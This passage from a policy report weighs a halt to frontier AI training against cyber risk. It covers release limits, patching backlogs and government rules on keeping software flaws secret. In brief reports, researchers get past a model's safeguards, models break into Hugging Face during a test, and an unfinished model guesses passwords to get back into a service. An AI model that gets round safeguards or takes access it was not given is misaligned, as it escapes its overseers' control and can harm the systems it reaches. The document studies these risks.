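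| Spread to later models | Makes copying by outsiders harder | Stops the developer's own successors, but not its rivals' | Same |

### Misuse, and two attempts to limit it

Developers can restrict how a model is used much more selectively than what it learns. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. An accountant could therefore use the model without getting its hacking ability. A training halt would have denied the accountant the model entirely and done nothing about models already on sale. If misuse were the only danger, the delayed release that the London statement calls for would be the better remedy.

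Anthropic had imposed a stricter release limit on itself in April, with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous outputs. When it planned to expand the programme, it admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to do so. Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after the April announcement.

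The restriction gave selected defenders a head start of about two months. It did not stop Anthropic from training Mythos 5, which was better at writing exploits, and it did not bind competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits and had its own safeguards, but Epoch AI notes that some people took the lack of a catastrophe afterwards as a sign that the fears were exaggerated.

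The second release limit was compulsory. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators thought this was the first use of export controls on access to a running AI model, rather than on shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

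The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the bypass exposed unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders could not tell what officials had relied on.

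Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

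For most of those 19 days, the order cut off defenders as well as attackers. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The company did not report stopping any training, though locking out its foreign researchers may have slowed some work. On 24 July it released Opus 5, which was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

### Theft and accidents inside the laboratory

Keeping a model from customers does not prevent someone from stealing its weights and running it without classifiers, identity checks or a developer watching for misuse. Access is also hard to confine to a few trusted organisations. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary by an accounting firm, mentions a report that someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor within about three weeks of the announcement. Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained what went wrong.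 The report concerned use of the model, with no suggestion that anyone had copied the weights.

A halt prevents the theft of a model's weights only if it comes before they exist. After that, the developer must guard, encrypt or delete them, whether or not it trains anything else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty on computing limits by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, gives this as a reason to stop early. Once a system can do catastrophic harm merely by running, it argues, governments have to control its use as well as the training of other systems. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than people, but the argument applies equally to a model that can hack. By that standard, a halt triggered when a model reaches a dangerous level comes too late, because that model already exists.

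Accidents can happen inside a lab before a model is ready for release. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

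Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a smaller incident. An unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. A model that behaved the same way but was better at hacking could do much more damage.

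Woodward and Rogoyski see much of the near-term risk as a containment problem. They blame the Hugging Face break-in on the people who switched off the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release, which had no bearing on that incident. Both points are fair, but neither rules out a halt. A developer whose containment has just failed has good reason to stop while it builds better containment. The halt would have to cover tests and internal use as well as training, because the break-in happened during a test.

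Such a halt could be short. It would end when the laboratory was secure, and a halt to prevent theft would end when the weights were well enough protected. Neither danger justifies stopping for years unless adequate protection takes that long to build.

### Why cyber skill is hard to halt separately

Stopping only the part of training that teaches hacking would probably not be enough, because much of the skill seems to come from training that has nothing to do with hacking. To repair a program, for example, a model has to understand how it can fail, and an attacker needs the same understanding. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to its coding and reasoning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that every other leading developer is pursuing the same general improvements.

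The best evidence comes from Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, which Anthropic deliberately did not train on cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 is nevertheless substantially better at them than Opus 4.8. The system card's figures come from tests with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
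| Open-source targets for which it built a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that turned a Firefox crash into a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Full exploits of known V8 flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The success rate on Firefox rose about sixfold without deliberate cyber training. An early version of Opus 5 also completed The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, in eight of ten attempts, which the institute considered comparable to Mythos Preview. Within four months of Anthropic withholding Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model had matched it on that network without anyone needing to steal or copy anything.

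Some signs suggest that coding skill can be separated from skill at writing exploits. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on some coding tests but wrote far fewer exploits than Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. Opus 5's lack of cyber training may explain the difference, but so might the models' size or something else in how Anthropic built them.

ITPro reports that Anthropic had earlier tried to hold the skill back directly, experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the model's documentation, describes Opus 4.7 as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cyber. A successful reduction would produce that pattern, but only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without those methods could show that they caused it. Even if they did, the evidence covers one modest step between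 models and does not show that a developer could keep the skill down through several generations of better coding.

Halting the growth of cyber skill therefore means, for now, halting much of the training that also makes models better at science and office work. A ban on dedicated hacking exercises would hold back those other skills far less, but developers could obey it while their models' cyber scores kept rising. Classifiers can make distinctions that training apparently can't. For example, Opus 5's classifiers let customers look for flaws in source code, which programmers need to do, but block them from writing exploits.

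Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, can spread the skill even faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open-weight Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, but that experts doubted there had been enough time. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. A release limit helps against distillation, since outsiders cannot train on outputs they never see, but it cannot stop them from developing the same ability themselves.

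### How much time a halt would buy

Suppose a leading developer stops for D months, and its nearest competitor outside the halt is g months behind and keeps its pace. The competitor will reach the next dangerous level g months after the leader would have reached it. The halt therefore delays that level by whichever number is smaller:

delay = min(D, g)

If a company with a four-month lead stops training for a year, the next level of capability arrives only four months late, because a competitor reaches it by then. During the other eight months, the company falls behind without delaying that level any further.

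| Who stops | Who continues | Gap | Most that the halt can delay the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Its nearest competitor | About 4 months | About 4 months |
| All US developers | Chinese open-weight developers | 6–7 months | 6–7 months |
| US and Chinese developers | The next country | Perhaps 2 years | Perhaps 2 years |
| Every developer able to reach the level | Nobody | None | The length of the halt |

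The first gap is roughly the distance between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of exploit writing, where the lead has since changed hands. The second is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber. It can serve as a proxy for the gap between countries because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Other estimates roughly agree. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China about seven months behind the United States in AI generally, and Scher and colleagues expect a US halt to gain around six months. The two-year figure also comes from Scher and colleagues, who present it only as likely.

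OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in cyber today, on 3 September 2026. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model that anyone can download will match its cyber abilities in March or April 2027. A halt by OpenAI alone, or even by every closed developer, would do little to change that date, because open-weight developers only have to match a model that already exists.

If only one country halted, the most capable model in the world after six or seven months might be one that anyone could run without safeguards and nobody could recall, which is a serious objection to such a halt. Followers might slow down without new frontier models to learn from, but they might also speed up by hiring researchers and winning customers from the companies that had stopped. The average lag can also understate the lag at the most dangerous step. Kimi K3, for example, completed no exploits in ExploitBench,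 while the best closed models completed many.

Even a universal halt may delay AI progress by less time than the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a two-year halt limited computing power but allowed research to continue, a training run at the limit could achieve as much by the end as a run with nine times the computing power would have at the start. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Finke adds that developers who expected a halt to expire could use the time to prepare for more intensive training afterwards.

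### When a halt would end

Existing treaties offer little guidance on the conditions for ending a halt. Finke surveyed arms and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. For a cyber halt, the main candidates are completed patching, which limits what any attacker can do; proven containment, which addresses accidents; and tested safeguards against misuse. Small changes in wording could make any of these conditions impossible to meet or let a developer meet it on the first day.

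If a halt had to last until every flaw was patched everywhere, it would never end, because many users are slow to patch, as the Log4j repairs showed, and programmers keep adding new flaws. If software makers only had to issue patches for the flaws the halted model had reported, a developer could end the halt at once by having the model examine very little software. A more workable rule would name the programs to be searched, set how much computing power the model must spend searching them, and require most users to have installed the resulting patches.

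Containment has a similar problem, because no number of failed escape attempts proves that escape is impossible. The barriers must also hold the next model, but they can be tested only on existing ones. A cautious regulator could always demand more proof, while a developer that writes its own standard can meet it quickly, as OpenAI did before its August restart.

The June order shows both problems with testing safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government learned of a bypass within three days. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant, and argued that the standard behind the order would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the controls ended 18 days later, after Anthropic dealt with the one reported technique.

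Finke describes an experiment with the same lesson. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and no tester got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A test's result therefore depends heavily on who takes part and for how long. A realistic condition would have to tolerate minor failures, and Anthropic has proposed grading each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

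Finke also considers two simpler conditions for ending a halt. The first is a fixed date, which everyone can verify but which may arrive before anything is safer. The second is a period without AI incidents, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident. A lack of incidents under restrictions is also poor evidence of what would happen without them.

Another possibility is to forbid certain abilities with no exit condition, such as autonomous cyberattacks above a stated level. Finke thinks this might work if the limit captured the risk accurately, but notes that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that developers could not game. Cyber skill also grows with coding skill, so a permanent limit on cyber would hold back coding until developers learned to separate the two.

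For an agreement that limits computing power, Finke recommends stopping for five years and using the time to set up an organisation that proposes the exit conditions. Five years is more than twice as long as Scher and colleagues expect a halt by the United States and China alone to hold. If the parties could not agree on the exit conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Any country could leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke includes this right mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

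## What defenders would lose if training stopped

A training halt would also stop progress in defenders' tools, since attackers and defenders use the same models. During a five-year halt, such as the one Finke proposes, software makers would have only 2026 models to help them find existing flaws, while spies and criminals kept searching for them by any means they had. A flaw that a better model could have found in an afternoon might remain unfixed for years in hospitals and power stations.

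The objection is most serious for organisations that cannot afford experts. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that poorly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past. Automation will probably change that, and these operators would then need cheap automated defence. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers that would have to stop training.

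### Flaws found, confirmed, patched and installed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it and then written and installed a patch. Far fewer flaws reach these later steps than are found.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gives the cleanest figures, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scoring favoured repair over discovery, with up to six points for a patch and two for demonstrating a flaw. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Each successful task cost about $152.

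*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary fuzzer could have found 34 of the planted flaws, but that the teams' systems found 22 that it could not. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, proof of each flaw and asked for a repair. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected them for 20 of those flaws. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing the flaw. Running Claude Code and a second repair agent cost about $340, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

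Anthropic says partners in its Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the project's first weeks, but outsiders can track only the work on open-source projects.

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 | Not applicable |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 25 | 25 | 12 (patches written) | Unknown |
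| Glasswing, open-source projects, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 629 | Unknown |
| Mozilla's Firefox, with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 | 271 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, to June 2026 | Hundreds | No figure | Dozens | Unknown |

The Glasswing figures come from a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Between May and November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, and they patched about 100. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

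Critics have sometimes made this record look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that this is lower than Anthropic's count because VulnCheck used a narrower status label in Anthropic's records, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen adds that the 94% confirmation rate covers only the sixth of the candidates that outside firms had reviewed. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

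Firefox is the best evidence for the objection. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla then fixed 271 while testing the stronger Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had stopped training after Opus 4.6, many of those flaws would probably still be there. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the stronger model may not explain the whole increase, but repairs increased along with reports.

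In OpenAI's defensive programme, Daybreak, people do more work on the model's findings before they reach the maintainer. *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme's open-source branch, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects. They checked every finding before reporting it, because the models produced many false positives, and then helped to write the patches. In other Daybreak work, OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws that a model had found in Chrome's V8 engine. Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction, which left attackers very little time to use them.

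Google, which also has the repair tool CodeMender, had found about 20 flaws with its Big Sleep agent by August 2025, by Meserole's account.

### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether a program's flaws are few enough to find and fix them all. If a program has 50 flaws and its maintainers fix 40, attackers lose most of their opportunities. If it has 10,000, fixing 40 changes almost nothing, and attackers may gain more from studying the published patches than they lose from the repairs. Defenders would therefore lose much more from a halt in training if flaws are few.

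The overlap between independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only one is the same, it probably has about 10,000. The method assumes that both teams search at random. Two teams with similar AI tools will look in similar places, so their overlap will be larger and the estimate will be too low.

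Before AI searches became common, privately held zero-days were rarely rediscovered, which suggested little overlap in what different searchers found. That overlap may now be rising. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's records in November, up from two in September. That is more than a fifth of the findings in the public ledger, though some may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings. In a more telling case, OpenAI reports that two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. If the patch was the reason, these expert attackers had been relying on very few flaws.

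Evidence from curl points the other way. The program seemed nearly free of undiscovered flaws in the spring, but by 9 October 2026 it had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no real sign that the wave of discoveries would end soon (Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, for 9 October). However, most reports to curl concern minor flaws. In well-audited programs, serious flaws may be scarce enough that fixing them matters, even if minor ones seem endless.

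Programmers also keep adding flaws to software. IOActive's *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026) cites tests of more than 100 models in which about 45% of AI-written code had a security weakness, a share that had barely changed in two years. Existing models would continue to write such code during a halt. But the figures give little reason to expect further training alone to make new code safer.

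### A model of a halt

A simple stock-and-flow model combines these rates. It tracks U, the flaws that have no patch, and W, the flaws that have a patch users haven't installed yet. Each month:

- U grows by n new flaws and shrinks by R repairs, so next month's U = U + n − R.
- Defenders find a share d of the unpatched flaws. R = d × U, unless maintainers cannot repair that many.
- Attackers find a share a of the same flaws, so their new zero-days are Z = a × U.
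- Patches take T months to reach users, so W is the number of repairs in the last T months.

All the numbers below are invented. There are 10,000 unpatched flaws at the start, 100 new ones appear each month, and patches take three months to install.

| Invented case | Defenders find each month (d) | Attackers find each month (a) | Most repairs a month | Unpatched after a year (U) | Found by attackers in the year (total Z) | Patched but not installed (W) |
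|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt that binds everyone | 2% | 0.5% | No limit | 8,900 | 570 | 550 |
| Training continues, both sides gain equally | 4% | 1% | No limit | 7,100 | 1,030 | 900 |
| Training continues, defenders gain more | 10% | 1% | No limit | 3,500 | 770 | 1,240 |
| Halt, limited repair | 2% | 0.5% | 150 | 9,400 | 580 | 450 |
| Training continues, limited repair | 4% | 1% | 150 | 9,400 | 1,170 | 450 |
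| Halt that attackers escape | 2% | 1% | No limit | 8,900 | 1,140 | 550 |

When both sides improve equally, continued training removes more flaws than a halt would, but attackers still find nearly twice as many in the first year. In the long run, the stock of flaws settles where repairs match new flaws, and attackers find n × a ÷ d a month, which is 25 whether or not training continues. The long-run result therefore depends on how fast defenders search relative to attackers, not on the absolute speed of either.

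If defenders gain more, then after about nine months attackers find fewer flaws each month than they would under a halt, and after about two years they have found fewer in total. This resembles the National Academies' expectation that AI will favour attackers first and perhaps defenders later. A temporary halt would postpone the period that favours attackers rather than remove it. After a one-year halt, there would be 8,900 unpatched flaws when the more capable models arrived instead of 10,000, a modest benefit unless defenders used the year to speed up repairs.

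When repair capacity is limited, finding vulnerabilities faster does not help defenders, because maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle. Glasswing's open-source figures look like this case, while Mozilla, which fixed what it found, is closer to the cases with unlimited repair. In the last row, attackers' tools improve while defenders' tools do not, so the halt does more harm than continued training that helps both sides equally. This is the strongest version of the defenders' objection, and it could happen if open-weight developers stayed outside the halt.

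The flaws in the last column are dangerous too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into working exploits, leaving less time to install the fix. Defenders therefore need to install fixes faster as they find flaws faster. Otherwise, zero-days that few people know about become publicly known N-days on systems that still lack the fix.

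### What existing models could still do

Defenders could keep using their current models during a training halt, and they would not soon run out of work for them. On 2 November, at least 28,000 of Glasswing's candidate flaws had been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported directly to a maintainer. At the average rate since May, patching the flaws already reported would take almost four years, though many of the reports will turn out to be false or too minor to act on.

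Companies have also used less capable models to make repairs on a large scale. In three weeks, they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's generally available Opus 4.7. That was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code. DARPA's contest systems are free to download, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that such tools are already changing how people hunt for flaws, at far lower cost than Mythos Preview. A halt that allowed better scaffolding would let defenders improve these systems without new training, though attackers could do the same.

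This reply works best for a halt that is short and binds everyone. Existing models may never find some of the flaws that a better model would, as Opus 4.6's results on Firefox suggest. If an attacker stole or secretly trained a better model, defenders would have nothing to match it. This matters more the longer the halt lasts, because the existing backlog would shrink and the risk of a secret project would grow.

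### The people who read the reports

AI has changed the work of maintaining curl. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes how confidently written reports of invented flaws overwhelmed the project until it stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. Good reports then arrived in large numbers. Assessing a report takes hours or days, and better reports take longer, but the fix is usually quick. In late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day.

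Users who dislike AI have urged the curl project to ignore these reports. Stenberg replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate and that leaving real flaws open would betray curl's users. But by then the main maintainers were close to their limit, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Attackers can read those reports too, but curl had rated over 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

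Ten days later, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, many with suggested patches. Curl had asked for the scan. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated one of them medium severity and the other 44 low. VulnCheck says that of the first 34 curl published, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

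Other maintainers have temporarily stopped security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its own from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and the pause was meant to help them keep going. No emergency occurred. Even so, the foundation published 34 vulnerability records in September, its highest monthly figure so far. Some maintainers have also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

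All this supports the view that people, rather than models, now limit repair. Better models could still help, because much of the work is judgement, which models might learn. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. A model that judged severity as maintainers do, and whose patches needed no two-week review, would save them a lot of time. A halt would delay such a model as well as models that are better at attacking.

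Money could relieve some of the shortage without new training. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The credits pay for more model use, which helps companies that have their own engineers but may only add to a volunteer's backlog.

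### Patches that arrive late or never

Even a finished patch can take a long time to reach users. The security tracker for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, lists a curl flaw (*CVE-2026-18924*) as fixed in two newer releases and still open in two older ones. The delay is worse for industrial equipment, where IOActive says replacement cycles last years and safety rules limit how quickly operators can patch. A water company that cannot install this year's patches gains little from a model that finds more flaws next year. It may even be worse off if attackers can turn each new patch into an exploit for its old machines.

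Warnings from national cyber agencies in 2026 mostly implied that attackers would benefit first from AI. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", as AI exposed decades of neglected flaws at once. According to IOActive, the centre assessed that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across UK critical infrastructure. In March, however, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the centre saw one short-term advantage for defenders, because attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

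In June, the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to use AI deliberately for defence. But the five practical steps in their statement were to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with outdated equipment, control access more tightly and prepare for incidents. None of these requires a more capable model than defenders already have, and for operators of old equipment, the steps would probably do more good than another year of frontier AI training.

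## Why intelligence and military services want the capability

The US National Security Agency (NSA) signed the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, which urged companies to patch faster. It is also the US government's main hacking agency, and much of its work depends on unpatched flaws. Under a training halt, governments would have to stop improving a capability that their own services want for spying, sabotage and war.

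### What states do with secret flaws

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. They write that most governments hack to protect themselves from foreign threats, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. Zero-days are most useful against careful targets, such as a foreign ministry that installs every update promptly.

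Espionage is the most common use, and a spy who stays hidden can read a target's messages for years. Sabotage is rarer. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days in Windows to reach the computers that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges and wrecked about a thousand of them around 2010.

Pre-positioning means breaking into an enemy's power or transport networks in peacetime and keeping the access for use in a war. In 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had done this in American infrastructure, keeping their access to some networks for at least five years. China denies it. The group often got in through flaws in network equipment, some of them already public, and then used stolen login details. A state can therefore do a great deal of harm without zero-days, so a model that only helped it map networks and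 keep access would still be valuable.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

An agency that finds a software flaw can keep it for its own operations or tell the software's maker, who will patch it for everyone, including the agency's targets. US agencies choose through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the charter that the U.S. government made public in November 2017, sets disclosure as the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

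The decision rests with an Equities Review Board that meets monthly. Its members come from the budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. A White House official directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat. A flaw goes through these steps:

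1. The agency that learns of a flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day, and they have five business days to claim an interest and agree or object.
3. If someone objects, specialists from the agencies concerned have seven business days to settle the matter. If they fail, it goes to the board.
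4. The board looks for consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The board weighs four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second group includes how useful the flaw is against important targets and whether another method would serve. The last two groups cover the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

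The exemptions are the weakest part. A flaw may bypass the board if the government obtained it under an agreement with a foreign or private partner, or if it is tied to certain sensitive operations. The agency reports such flaws to the board's chair, and members learn how many there are, but the details of the exemptions are in a classified annex. An agency that bought an exploit under a confidentiality agreement might therefore never have to argue for keeping the flaw secret.

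Public reporting is limited. The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary, which SecurityWeek notes "may" go to Congress. Congress made reporting to lawmakers mandatory in 2019. The first public count showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret, but it did not show how many the government was still withholding. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether disclosure is the default in practice.

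### The British and Chinese systems

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process a year later and acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds (GCHQ, 2018). IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that decisions pass through a technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee, and that each is reviewed within twelve months. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), says GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit. The Commissioner has had a statutory duty to oversee these decisions since December 2022. The US process has no equivalent independent overseer.

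Britain relies on a narrower group of people to decide whether to disclose a flaw. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, objected that these people came almost entirely from the intelligence community. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre defended its dual role as part of GCHQ, arguing that if it were independent, spies would still look for flaws and defenders would have less say over them. That is a fair reason to include defenders in the decision, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else. SecurityWeek adds that each country exempts flaws shared by the other, so the country that receives a flaw may not review it.

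China's rule differs because it covers flaws that private companies find or hear about. Three government bodies issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Suppliers must patch flaws promptly and report them to the industry ministry within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the two-day duty. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

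The Log4j flaw was an early test of China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the government. An Alibaba engineer reported the flaw to Apache in November 2021, and the following month China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to tell the government promptly.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that government agencies learn of | Those known to GCHQ | Those that companies find or receive reports of |
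| Who decides whether to keep a flaw | Board from about ten departments and agencies | GCHQ and its cyber security centre | No published procedure |
| Published test for keeping it | Demonstrable, overriding interest | Clear and overriding benefit | None |
| Outside check | Reports to Congress | Independent commissioner | None published |

The rule has a defensive purpose, since a ministry that hears of flaws early can warn operators, but it also gives the state a supply of unpatched flaws. According to B2B Cyber Security, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned that China could pass these flaws to its hackers at once and suspected that this explained a steady flow of Chinese zero-days. This suspicion is an inference from timing and institutional links, and nobody has traced a particular attack to a particular company's report.

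### What the loss of EternalBlue cost

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing, and it worked without any action by the victim. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

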